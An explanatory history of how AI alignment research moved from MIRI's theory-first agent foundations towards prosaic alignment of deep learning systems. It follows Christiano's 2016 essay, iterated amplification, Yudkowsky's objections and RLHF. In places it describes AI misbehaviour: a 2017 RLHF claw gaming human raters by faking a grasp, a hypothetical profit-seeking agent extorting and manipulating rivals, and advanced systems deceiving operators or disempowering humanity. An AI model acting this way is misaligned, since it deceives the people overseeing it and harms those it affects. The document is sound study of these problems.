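# Why AI alignment turned slowly to deep learning: accounts by early advocates of working with current methods

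## Alignment research before 2016 and the rise of deep learning

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems try to do what their operators or designers intend. The field took shape in the 2000s among a small group of theorists, well before anyone had built a system powerful enough to make the problem urgent, and most of its early work was mathematics and philosophy about idealized reasoners. During the 2010s the rest of AI research switched to deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots and coding agents. In November 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should work on "prosaic AI", his term for highly capable AI built by scaling up known methods, without new ideas about how intelligence works. The field eventually moved toward working on such systems, but it took years, and the people who were there give different reasons for the delay.

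Researchers call work on aligning such systems prosaic alignment. "Prosaic" describes the kind of AI, so the term covers any alignment technique, however exotic.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counted this assistant as aligned but mistaken. A better-informed assistant would be more useful, but no more aligned. He conceded that the definition was very imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine.

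In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used a stricter definition than Christiano's. They reserved the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they wanted a formal understanding of why anyone should be confident that it does. A researcher who uses Christiano's definition can see the value of modest progress on today's systems, but the same progress may look irrelevant to someone who uses the stricter one. This difference probably explains some of the later disagreement over current methods.

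### Theory first

Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the main home of early alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), the institute at first intended to build a safe advanced AI and only later turned to studying the dangers of advanced AI.

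Alignment researchers in those years usually studied the utility maximizer, an idealized agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value on a fixed scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would score highest by turning the Earth into a paperclip factory and stopping anyone from interfering. Researchers could reason about such a machine without specifying how it worked inside. Burden et al. point out that AI research at large was also moving towards models of rational agents that maximize expected value.

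Theory-first research aims to understand ideal reasoning and agency before aligning any particular kind of system. MIRI's programme of this kind is called agent foundations, and Soares and Fallenstein set out the case for it in December 2014. They began with an experiment in which two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. They argued that a system smarter than its makers would find far stranger solutions, so no amount of good behaviour in tests could establish that it was safe outside them.

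Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of general intelligence something like the theory of computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to search the whole tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that in many fields application had come before theory, but held that certain theoretical insights had to come first where mistakes could kill people.

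Some alignment researchers before 2016 asked how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, and which decision is best when an exact copy of the agent faces the same choice. They also studied logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and asked how an agent can trust a successor that reasons the way it does.

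The last of these gives a good idea of the work. Suppose an AI is about to build a smarter version of itself. It cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It needs a general guarantee instead. Say the successor will act only after finding a proof, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. The parent then wants to establish, for every action, that if T proves the action safe, it really is safe. If the parent also reasons in T, it needs T to prove statements of the form

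□φ → φ

where □φ means "T proves φ". Here a theorem of the logician Martin Löb gets in the way. It states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. A parent that could prove the guarantee for every φ could therefore prove every φ, including that a disastrous action is safe, and its proofs would be worthless. The parent can escape by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor's. But then the successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

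Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a draft written for mathematicians. Christiano had helped refine the research at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, four years before he made his case for prosaic AI. Real agents would presumably reason with probabilities instead of formal proofs, and the researcher Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to such agents. But he did not explain how they could trust their successors. Twelve years later, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) were still sketching what they called basic results for that case in *Understanding Trust*. Much of the problem's appeal, for people who did not know what powerful AI would look like, was that it could be stated without reference to training data or neural networks.

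One reader questioned this order of work in *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a discussion on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field talked. The reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of machine safety before building the machines. The reader's argument, which did not depend on later progress in deep learning, was that safety and capability would have to "co-evolve" and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

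### Deep learning

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, programmers start with random weights, feed in an example such as a photograph, and measure how far the output is from the right answer. They compute how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. Repeated over millions of examples, this makes the network good at the task. The learning is "deep" when the calculations run through many layers. Nobody writes the rules the trained network uses to recognize a cat, and it is very hard to work them out from the weights.

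The idea of deep learning was decades old by 2012, but better hardware now let researchers train much larger networks. After that, a good deal of progress came from scaling, which means improving models mainly by adding computing power, data and parameters (mostly weights). Burden et al. reproduce an estimate that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015, and roughly every ten months after that.

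Four events changed what people expected of the method:

- In 2012 AlexNet, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one.
- In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, which could also do sums, answer questions and write essays when a user described the task or gave a few examples.
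- In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that put such language models in front of the general public.

Whether alignment researchers were slow to turn to deep learning depends on which system should have convinced them that it mattered. AlexNet came out in 2012, two years before MIRI's agenda, but it only labelled pictures, and AlphaGo, in 2016, only played Go. GPT-3, in 2020, was a single network that handled many tasks nobody had trained it for separately. A researcher who changed course that year was slow if AlexNet should have been enough, but prompt if the evidence only became convincing with GPT-3.

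Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, observe that the main texts of early alignment research framed the problem in terms of symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, or older machine learning, rather than deep learning. This is a fair generalization, but MIRI's researchers did consider learning. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that programmers could not specify human intentions directly, just as they could not write down a rule for recognizing cats, so a machine would have to learn those intentions from data. They also warned that a system trained on examples of happy humans might infer that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and build crude animatronics.

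A few years later, researchers observed a small failure of this type. Christiano and others were developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. In a 2017 experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, people watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. The example also shows why researchers want scalable oversight, meaning methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided.

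### The people and the four explanations

Christiano went on to lead alignment work at OpenAI and was later head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center. He also recently joined OpenAI's board (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Rohin Shah is a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who for years wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of the field's papers. Richard Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and then at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the largest early funder of AI safety research.

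There are four main candidates for what held the field back.

**Doctrine** means a belief that current methods could not matter, or that nobody could align systems built with them. A person can hold the second belief without the first. The best evidence for either would be documents from the time showing people turning down work on neural networks on principle, especially if they kept doing so after GPT-3. The 2014 agenda comes close. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence, but thought it "unlikely that such systems could then be aligned with human interests". This suggests that they held the second belief but not the first. Even the second was not firm enough to keep MIRI away from current methods entirely, since MIRI produced a machine-learning agenda (Taylor et al., 2016).

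**Personnel** means who was available and what they were good at. If this caused the delay, attempts to start practical work should have stalled for lack of people who could do it. Once the work got going, newcomers with machine-learning training should have done most of it while the older researchers continued with theory. The early field was tiny. Soares wrote or co-wrote all six of the supporting papers that MIRI listed in its overview of the agenda. But a small staff of theorists is weak evidence by itself, much weaker than a failed search for engineers would be, because an organisation that believes in theory will hire theorists.

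Another possible explanation is that **institutions**, meaning funding, prestige and employers, slowed the turn to deep learning. If so, researchers should have wanted to do practical work before anyone would pay for it or publish it, and the work should have picked up soon after grants and jobs appeared. Burden et al. report that deep learning drew new talent and money into the field, that new institutions followed, and that technology companies began to study safety themselves. This fits the explanation, but it would also fit if researchers had changed their minds first and the money had followed.

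**Honest uncertainty** means that nobody could yet tell which methods would lead to powerful AI. One would then expect machine-learning researchers outside the alignment field to have been unsure as well, and alignment researchers to have moved soon after each new piece of evidence. Soares and Fallenstein wanted results that would hold up whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or a hundred, and said that without working designs most of the work on real systems could hardly begin. Outsiders were not obviously quicker to update. Ngo and colleagues cite two surveys of machine-learning researchers, published in 2018 and 2022, whose median dates for AI outperforming humans at all tasks were 2061 and 2059. GPT-3 came out between the two and the median barely moved. (The surveys asked about dates, so they are only indirect evidence of what the respondents thought of deep learning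 as a route.)

To the extent that nearly everyone worked on theory, uncertainty about which kind of AI would come can't be the whole explanation. The natural response to that uncertainty is to spread researchers over several kinds, including the kind that already exists.

The four explanations can all be true at once. A few founders might doubt that anyone can align neural networks, at a time when nobody can prove them wrong. They might then recruit mathematicians, while donors who care about the problem fund the only group working on it. A few years later, the founders may have changed their minds but still have nobody on staff who can train a large model. An early member might remember the doubt and a later one the hiring problem, and both would be right. People who have explained the delay since ChatGPT's release also remember it knowing how things turned out, so what they wrote before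 2020 is better evidence of what they believed then.

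## Christiano's 2016 case for aligning systems built with known methods

Christiano published "Prosaic AI alignment" on his blog on 19 November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and more than three years before GPT-3. He argued that prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, although he was far from sure that anyone would ever build it. The essay has no experiments and almost no mathematics. Christiano (2018) later included it in a sequence of his essays on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, in the part that states the problem.

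### The argument

In the essay, prosaic AI, a term Ngo has since criticized, had to be capable enough to replicate human behaviour. Christiano put the chance of such AI at more than 10%. He thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power do surprisingly well compared with programs that depend on somebody understanding how to think. He guessed that even in 1990, a person forced to describe concretely how human-level AI might work could have given the same family of methods a 10–20% chance.

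Christiano expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. Suppose they use it to run a company without human managers, and the reward is profit. The system might make cheaper widgets than any human firm, but it might also influence governments, or extort and manipulate its rivals. While it is fairly weak, the law can keep it in check and the shareholders can enjoy the profits. Once it is much more powerful than its owners and the police, they are in trouble. Researchers know how to reward a quantity that is easy to calculate, such as profit, but not what the shareholders actually want.

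Developers could refuse to let powerful systems act on their own. But anyone who defected would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors with strong enough systems could overtake the careful majority. Christiano thought the world would probably cope, but he was still very unhappy with a significant risk of permanent damage. He thought the risk would be worse if AI progress was surprisingly fast or politics was tense.

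Christiano argued that building prosaic AI might not teach anyone how to align it. By definition, its makers would build it without any deep new insight. They would learn which network designs and training tricks work, and they would have a real system to experiment on. Christiano guessed that this could make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but it wouldn't help much if they had no idea how to proceed. He pointed out that a programmer in 2016 could already write code that might become superhuman, given enough computing power and a lot of fiddling, but nobody could write code for any of the leading alignment proposals.

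Christiano also used the possibility of prosaic AI, built with known methods, to answer people who said that useful work must wait until we know what powerful AI looks like. If prosaic AI is plausible, we may already know roughly what powerful AI looks like. Someone who can't do anything useful about it today would probably still be stuck when it arrived. The alignment proposals of the time also hardly depended on the missing details. Christiano thought that an approach that worked for even one version of those details would be a big accomplishment, and that it was premature to worry about other versions before anyone had found such an approach.

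None of this is an argument for training neural networks. Christiano thought researchers needed some good ideas before they would know which experiments to run, and that the problem was nearly as tractable without the finished system as with it. A theorist could accept his whole argument, switch to studying systems built with known methods, and still do only theoretical work. So a lack of experiments in the next year or two doesn't show that people had rejected his view.

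### How much one more researcher is worth

Christiano gave a partly quantitative answer to the people who wanted to wait. He wrote that even in the worst case, where alignment needs a completely different approach for each possible value of some unknown detail, knowing that detail in advance would speed up the work by at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely value.

Suppose there are three candidate designs for powerful AI, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A researcher who works on the most likely design has a 50% chance of doing relevant work. Knowing in advance which design would be used would therefore only double the expected value of the work.

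In the comments, a reader asked whether p should be the probability of the least likely value. If the field divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities, and the 20% design turns out to be the real one, then only a fifth of the work was relevant, and foreknowledge would have multiplied the relevant work by five. Christiano replied that he was thinking of the expected value of the first unit of effort, which a sensible person would spend on the most likely possibility. He agreed that an unlucky researcher could achieve far less. The reader accepted this but pointed out that a group would still want to cover several possibilities to reduce the risk. That seems right, but it doesn't justify waiting, because ignorance of the details only makes early work less valuable by some moderate factor.

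Christiano's argument about timing also relied on diminishing returns. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times more important if AI arrived within 15 years than if it came later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem before it arrived. And he thought AI that came soon was much more likely to be prosaic.

He gave no formula for dividing researchers between different kinds of AI, but it is easy to supply one. Suppose work on scenario i only pays off if that kind of AI arrives, which has probability pᵢ. Suppose also that the payoff grows with the logarithm of the effort Eᵢ, so that every doubling of effort adds the same amount. The total expected value is

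V = Σ pᵢ · log Eᵢ

and the value of a little more effort on scenario i is

∂V/∂Eᵢ = pᵢ / Eᵢ

In words, one more researcher is worth the probability of the scenario divided by the effort already spent on it.

In an invented field of 20 people, one works on prosaic AI, which has a probability of 10%, and the other 19 work on AI that needs new ideas, which has a probability of 90%. Dividing each probability by the number of people already working on that scenario gives the value of a new recruit, which is 0.1/1 = 0.1 for prosaic AI and 0.9/19 ≈ 0.047 for the alternative. The recruit is worth about twice as much on prosaic AI, even though it is less likely, because so few people work on it.

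This reasoning alone, however, doesn't make prosaic AI the largest focus, as Christiano wanted. At a probability of 10%, the best division of the original 20 researchers puts two on prosaic AI and 18 on the rest, since 0.1/2 = 0.9/18. To make prosaic AI the largest focus, he needed the factor of ten. In the extreme case where prosaic AI would always come within 15 years and every other kind would come later, the weights are 0.1 × 10 = 1 for prosaic AI and 0.9 for the rest, and the best division puts between ten and eleven of the 20 people on prosaic AI. With a factor of five it would be about seven. The claim that prosaic AI should come first therefore depends on a rough guess about timing, though the claim that *somebody* should work on it holds under a wide range of assumptions.

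Christiano had other reasons for starting with systems built with known methods. He thought that whatever kind of AI people eventually built would probably use many of the same techniques, so the work would carry over. He also thought a concrete model was one of the best ways to make progress, even for someone who was sure that at least one big conceptual change was still to come. He wasn't worried about wasting effort if the problem turned out to be easy, because researchers should then be able to solve it now and move on.

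### "Probably infeasible"

The formula leaves out the chance that the work can succeed. If a reader thinks this chance is a hundred times lower for prosaic AI than for the alternative, the new recruit's work in the example is worth 0.001 on prosaic AI and 0.047 on theory, so the recruit should obviously do theory. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, held more or less this position. They thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible, and that humanity would be in serious trouble if people built human-level AI before understanding intelligence much more deeply.

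Christiano replied that nobody should be confident about this, because showing that a problem can't be solved means ruling out every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of yet. He compared it to claiming that nobody can break into a particular computer system. The existing arguments were nowhere near rigorous enough to support such a claim.

He added that if MIRI was right, the world badly needed to know, because researchers wouldn't be able to catch up quickly once prosaic AI existed, and preventing a catastrophe would depend on coordination among the people building it. AI researchers probably wouldn't change course, or even discuss such coordination seriously, without very strong evidence that the problem was intractable. He thought a serious attempt to solve it was a good way to get that evidence.

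The point about coordination is the better of the two. The point about ruling out every solution works only against someone who is certain there isn't one. A pessimist can doubt that anybody will find a solution in the next 15 years without having a proof that none exists.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano also had a candidate solution, and much of the later argument was about that. He called an early version ALBA and a later one iterated amplification. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes it as training an AI progressively by breaking a task down into simpler sub-tasks. In outline, it goes like this:

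1. Train a model to answer simple questions the way a person would.
2. Give the person many copies of the model. Faced with a harder question, the person splits it into easier ones, hands them to the copies and combines their answers. This is amplification. The team is slow, but it can do more than the person or the model alone.
3. Train a new model to give the team's answers directly. This is distillation, and it makes the process fast again.
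4. Go back to the second step with the new model.

In symbols, Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(Aₙ)), where Aₙ is the model after n rounds. If the person always splits a question into ten, then three rounds put roughly a thousand small pieces of human-like thinking behind each answer. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

The scheme could help with safety because the team supervising each new model should be smarter than the model. One person can't check a superhuman system's work alone, but might be able to with a thousand trustworthy assistants. The scheme works only if each round adds capability without adding unintended goals.

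In *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano presented the scheme as a general outline in which researchers could use different algorithms, and suggested that the intuitions behind it might matter more than the scheme itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) listed the scheme among the "major contenders" under the current machine-learning paradigm. Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI at the time, so by 2020 at least one person there was comparing plans for prosaic AI in detail.

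### Taylor's map of the disagreement

In January 2017 Jessica Taylor, the MIRI researcher who had led its machine-learning agenda, tried to work out why Christiano and MIRI disagreed. She asked whether researchers should try to align "messy" AI, such as a network that gradient descent happens to find, or develop "principled" AI from something like probability theory. She used "the MIRI view" to mean the view of Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein. Taylor listed the intuitions behind each position instead of comparing arguments, and checked MIRI's with Soares.

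Christiano and MIRI agreed that a very intelligent system could have silly goals, and that advanced systems would tend to seek resources and deceive their operators. They also agreed that patching one failure would usually just lead to another.

On the MIRI side, Taylor described the intuition that a confusing subject often becomes simple once someone finds the algorithm underneath. People who don't look for it tend to hide what they don't understand inside a black box. For example, if you train a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true, you may get good predictions, but you still don't understand how anyone should reason about unproved mathematics. That understanding is inside the network, where it doesn't help you. An idealized algorithm would let you explain why a system takes each action, and it would be rather suspicious to believe that the system was aligned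 without one.

Christiano's intuitions came from a different kind of technical work. In his experience, almost every technical problem is either tractable or intractable for a good reason, so researchers should alternate between proposing solutions and looking for the obstacle that rules them out. He also thought that alignment researchers, being few, were unlikely to build better AI than everyone else, so they should learn to align whatever everyone else was building. And he thought good reasoning might be messy, like biology, in which case there would be no neat algorithm to find.

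Taylor found all of these intuitions at least somewhat compelling. She was "still somewhat optimistic" about turning arbitrary AI capabilities into aligned ones, so not everyone at MIRI dismissed Christiano's case. She also suspected that the two programmes might help each other. Researchers could use theory to find an ideal but impossibly slow way of reasoning, and then use something like ALBA to turn it into a practical system.

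The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that both sides were too optimistic. Dai argued that an aligned AI has to represent complicated human values in some form, so it takes more resources to design, maintain and secure than an AI with a simple goal. Dai also doubted that Christiano would find any fundamental obstacle, because efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist among all possible designs, though they might take much longer to build.

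Christiano answered that he wanted a recipe for a particular line of AI research, rather than a verdict on every possible design. The recipe would take that research's hardware, models and training methods and produce a competitive system that isn't trying to do anything bad. Ideally, the extra work would grow more slowly than the research project itself. He granted that alignment would add some overhead, but asked why it should obviously be 100% rather than 1%. He also admitted that one of the problems under discussion might be insurmountable, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

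Another commenter insisted that nobody could call a superintelligent system safe without a mathematical theory showing why. This is close to doctrine, since it would rule out most work on neural networks regardless of experimental results. Christiano said he could imagine exceptions, such as a system whose intelligence comes only from imitating an intelligent person. Dai's objection, by contrast, was a guess about drawbacks that nobody could measure in 2017. It applied to MIRI's plans as well as Christiano's, so it gave no one a reason to prefer theory.

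### Yudkowsky's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Yudkowsky in May 2018, in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky couldn't see how amplification would preserve alignment, because a system of aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned. He compared such a system to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use the room to order the food they like. Similarly, in what Yudkowsky called a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", thousands of decent people each handle one small step but can't steer the result if none of them understands it.

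He asked Christiano to imagine assistants who live for one day, long enough to learn algebra but not calculus, and asked how any number of them could invent an advanced, calculus-based technique for training neural networks. He thought they could do it only by mechanically running a program they didn't understand, and then their good intentions would be irrelevant.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but he thought misalignment comes from particular processes that search hard for the wrong thing. His plan was to start with weak systems that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. He proposed to test whether small steps can add up to difficult thinking by running experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Yudkowsky's own example, inventing new algorithms, was far beyond the models of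 2018, so the weakness of those systems, rather than anyone's convictions, kept the two from settling the question.

Yudkowsky's other main objection was about side effects. If you train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube, you can easily test whether a program solves the cube. It is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory chips send out mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky was excited by the idea that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy human would avoid this problem, but he thought perfect imitation was harder than superhuman performance. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one that copies the player's style so well that a scholar can't tell the difference. He therefore thought you would need a dangerous superintelligence before you could build the imitation.

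Christiano accepted that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He hoped that a smarter overseer could look inside a weaker model and spot harmful side effects, and that other techniques could find the rare situations in which a model would fail badly. He said both problems were hard and that if either was impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed. He and Yudkowsky agreed that an aligned system must not be much slower than its rivals. Yudkowsky suggested that a 20-fold slowdown might be tolerable, but Christiano thought even a tenfold one was almost hopeless.

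Christiano argued that most of these difficulties would affect agent foundations too, and that working on decision theory or logical uncertainty in the meantime looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". Agent foundations research could avoid them only if its supporters planned to do without large-scale machine learning, which he considered a very serious handicap.

Readers continued the argument in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. One quoted Yudkowsky's analogy with evolution, in which natural selection "trained" humans for the single goal of spreading their genes, but we ended up with hundreds of other goals and no explicit desire to do that. Yudkowsky expected the same from any current way of producing general intelligence. Christiano answered that evolution made no attempt to prevent this. He said human trainers could test a model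 in situations where the intended goal and other goals would lead to different behavior, and could use a system nearly as smart as the model to supervise it. He thought the task was more like breeding animals to be docile, and that people might be able to breed docile superhumans with methods they already had.

It was largely doctrine that nobody could align systems built with current methods. Yudkowsky's objections didn't depend on doubts about whether deep learning would work. In another exchange about Christiano's plan, he allowed that gradient descent could produce human-level thinking with enough computing power, but he expected it to come with "weird squiggles", meaning odd departures from what the trainers wanted, which more computing power wouldn't remove. Overall, he thought amplification couldn't produce an aligned powerful AI unless you already had an aligned superintelligence.

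But he held this view less rigidly than the word "doctrine" suggests. He listed what would make him start to take a practical interest in the scheme, and said that he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that would align a powerful AI either. He also recommended "throwing as much money at Paul as he says he can use", so it seems unlikely that he was trying to keep people away from prosaic alignment. His pessimism may still have discouraged readers who trusted his judgement, but that is an inference. He and Christiano were arguing about which research was promising, and neither was explaining why the field had been slow.

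They never fully resolved the dispute. AI Impacts' later interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, lists among its main points that many of his disagreements with MIRI were still messy and imprecise. One of Yudkowsky's points looks weaker now. In 2018 he called it a "pretty huge ask" for an AI to imitate people well enough to preserve qualities such as being smart and being good. Language models have since become very good at imitating human writing without first becoming superintelligent. It is harder to say whether they imitate human goodness as reliably.

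### Gauthier and the horses

Jon Gauthier, a computer scientist, raised a different worry soon after attending a 2018 Open Philanthropy workshop on AI safety. He cited Christiano's essay as an example of the assumption that work on present methods would help with the dangers of much more advanced AI. He thought this assumption ignored the possibility that the methods would change.

His example was New York in the 1890s, where more than a hundred thousand horses pulled cabs, buses and freight. They covered the streets in manure, which attracted flies and spread typhoid, and they often died there after less than three years of work. A sensible city planner would have looked for better ways to remove the waste. Motor vehicles then replaced the horses, which ended the manure problem but brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, problems no expert on horses could have prepared for.

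Gauthier saw two ways in which alignment researchers might repeat the planner's mistake. They might work on a problem that later systems don't have, or pick the right problem but produce a solution that only works with the technology of their day. For example, collisions were a danger with both horses and cars, but knowing how to stop runaway horses didn't help people design airbags. He listed features of machine learning that he thought might not last, including gradient-based learning, reinforcement learning and the practice of training a system before deploying it. He believed most of the features he listed would probably be obsolete within decades.

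Gauthier's objection was that researchers should consider how strong the current paradigm was before betting on it, though he admitted that he found the probability of a change hard to quantify. He didn't say that the paradigm was bound to end, or that prosaic AI was impossible to align.

Christiano had already answered part of this in 2016. His argument required only a reasonable chance of prosaic AI, and he expected later systems to share many techniques with it. He also commented on Gauthier's draft, and a reviewer named Paul, presumably Christiano, was one of four who suggested that safety research might remain useful after a change of paradigm. Gauthier agreed about the most philosophical parts of the field but was unconvinced about the more technical work. The paradigm has held up well so far, since developers still build the leading AI systems by training neural networks with gradient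 descent, and reinforcement learning has become more important since 2018.

Gauthier couldn't have known that. His argument was awkward for Christiano because, if philosophical work is the most likely to survive a change of methods, someone who expects such a change has a good reason to prefer theory, even without believing that neural networks are impossible to align.

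## What Christiano has said since about his own turn to practical work

Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, within about a year of his essay on prosaic AI, and spent most of the next four years on experiments. He went back to theory at the start of 2021. He has talked at length about why he chose practical work and why he disagrees with MIRI, but much less about why so few others were doing practical work. He came closest to naming a cause in 2023, when he defended his own record.

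### Interviews and posts, 2018 to 2022

In a 2018 podcast interview, Christiano said his job was a mixture of writing code, running experiments and working out what researchers would need in order to build aligned AI five, ten or twenty years later. He thought that public discussion of AI safety had grown faster than AI itself, and that the share of people working on it full-time had perhaps doubled. But the numbers were still tiny, and he could point to maybe a few papers at a leading machine-learning conference that aimed directly at getting AI to do what people want. Not long before, there had been none.

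He gave no reason for the earlier lack of papers, so the interview doesn't directly support any of the four explanations. He did say it would be "incredibly cheap" to increase the amount of technical research by 10%. This could mean that money was no longer the obstacle by 2018, or only that the field was so small that 10% of it was a handful of people.

In August 2019 Christiano told AI Impacts that he saw at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the alignment problem on paper in advance. He said that MIRI's pessimism depended on a complicated cluster of intuitions that very few machine-learning researchers shared or even understood. Those researchers commonly expected to try a lot of things, run into some problems, and probably solve them.

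This limits how much of the slow turn to deep learning MIRI's pessimism can explain. It could have deterred only people who shared it, and by Christiano's account hardly anyone in machine learning did. Those researchers had a different reason not to work on alignment, since they expected to fix problems as they arose. Christiano didn't say that either belief delayed the work, so any such effect is an inference.

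He also described his arguments with MIRI to AI Impacts. He was optimistic about adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to handle them. People at MIRI would answer that this missed the essence of the problem. Christiano wanted to know how they knew what the essence was, since hardly any solutions had been proposed that could have failed yet. In his experience, people often poke at a technical problem, get nowhere, and then solve it after ten years of effort. But he thought MIRI had given "a lot of ground" over the previous four years on how hopeless it was to specify a good objective for an AI. He took some of the blame for the remaining disagreement because he hadn't explained his arguments clearly enough.

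Two years later Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked him about agent foundations. Christiano called this mostly a question of method. He liked to work on a concrete alignment problem until he got stuck for lack of, say, a theory of optimization, because by then he would know what the theory had to do. Starting with the theory was "not totally crazy", but he thought research was much harder when you couldn't state what you were looking for.

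Christiano thought method was only part of why he differed from MIRI. He was also more hopeful, and told Filan he saw about a 50% chance of finding a nice algorithm for aligning something like contemporary deep learning. He said it was often unclear which of his disagreements were about facts and which were about working styles. He was going to do some theory because he was a theorist, and not always because he thought it was the most valuable thing anyone could do.

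That remark gives some support to the personnel explanation. Christiano had trained in theoretical computer science and had just left a job running OpenAI's language-model alignment team to spend his time thinking. If the best-known advocate of working on prosaic AI chose his work partly because it suited his temperament, the mathematicians at MIRI may well have done so too.

In June 2022 Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for expecting disaster in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He began by agreeing that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that dangerous systems could plausibly arrive soon without any consensus about the danger, and that the world might respond unproductively even if there was a consensus. These points are about the future and support none of the four explanations, but they show that someone could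 share much of Yudkowsky's alarm and still want to work on neural networks.

### The doubt about expensive feedback

In January 2023 Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his account of why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He wrote that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, for "more boring reasons" than the ones that worried him. He wanted to work on what happens when people can't judge an AI's actions properly, but his colleagues had little interest in the deeper problems of a method they never expected anyone to use.

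The boring reasons presumably included the amount of human labor required. For illustration, if a program needed a score for each of ten million actions before it learned a task, a person scoring one action every three seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost three years without a day off. When the score comes from a video game, the computer supplies it automatically.

This is the closest Christiano has come to naming a cause, and it best fits the explanation that researchers were honestly uncertain. People outside the alignment field shared the doubt, and a single experiment could do a lot to settle it. A researcher could also have this doubt without believing that neural networks were hopeless or that theory had to come first. But Christiano was recalling private conversations from at least six years earlier. He didn't name the doubters, and he was writing in defense of the work that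 proved them wrong.

Another reason to read the post with some care is that Christiano has since confirmed signing OpenAI's standard departure agreement in 2021, which restricted criticism of the company. He disputes one critic's account of the agreement's legal and practical effect. The agreement matters more for what he wrote about OpenAI than for what he wrote about researchers before 2017.

### How RLHF works

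RLHF reduces the cost by training a second network to stand in for the person. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The model produces two outputs for the same task, and a person picks the better one.
2. After collecting many such choices, researchers train a second network, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every output a score.
3. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce outputs with high scores.
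4. People compare some of the new outputs, researchers update the reward model, and the cycle starts again.

In the usual version, if the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is about 73%, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A few thousand choices may be enough to train a reward model, which can then score millions of outputs without more human work.

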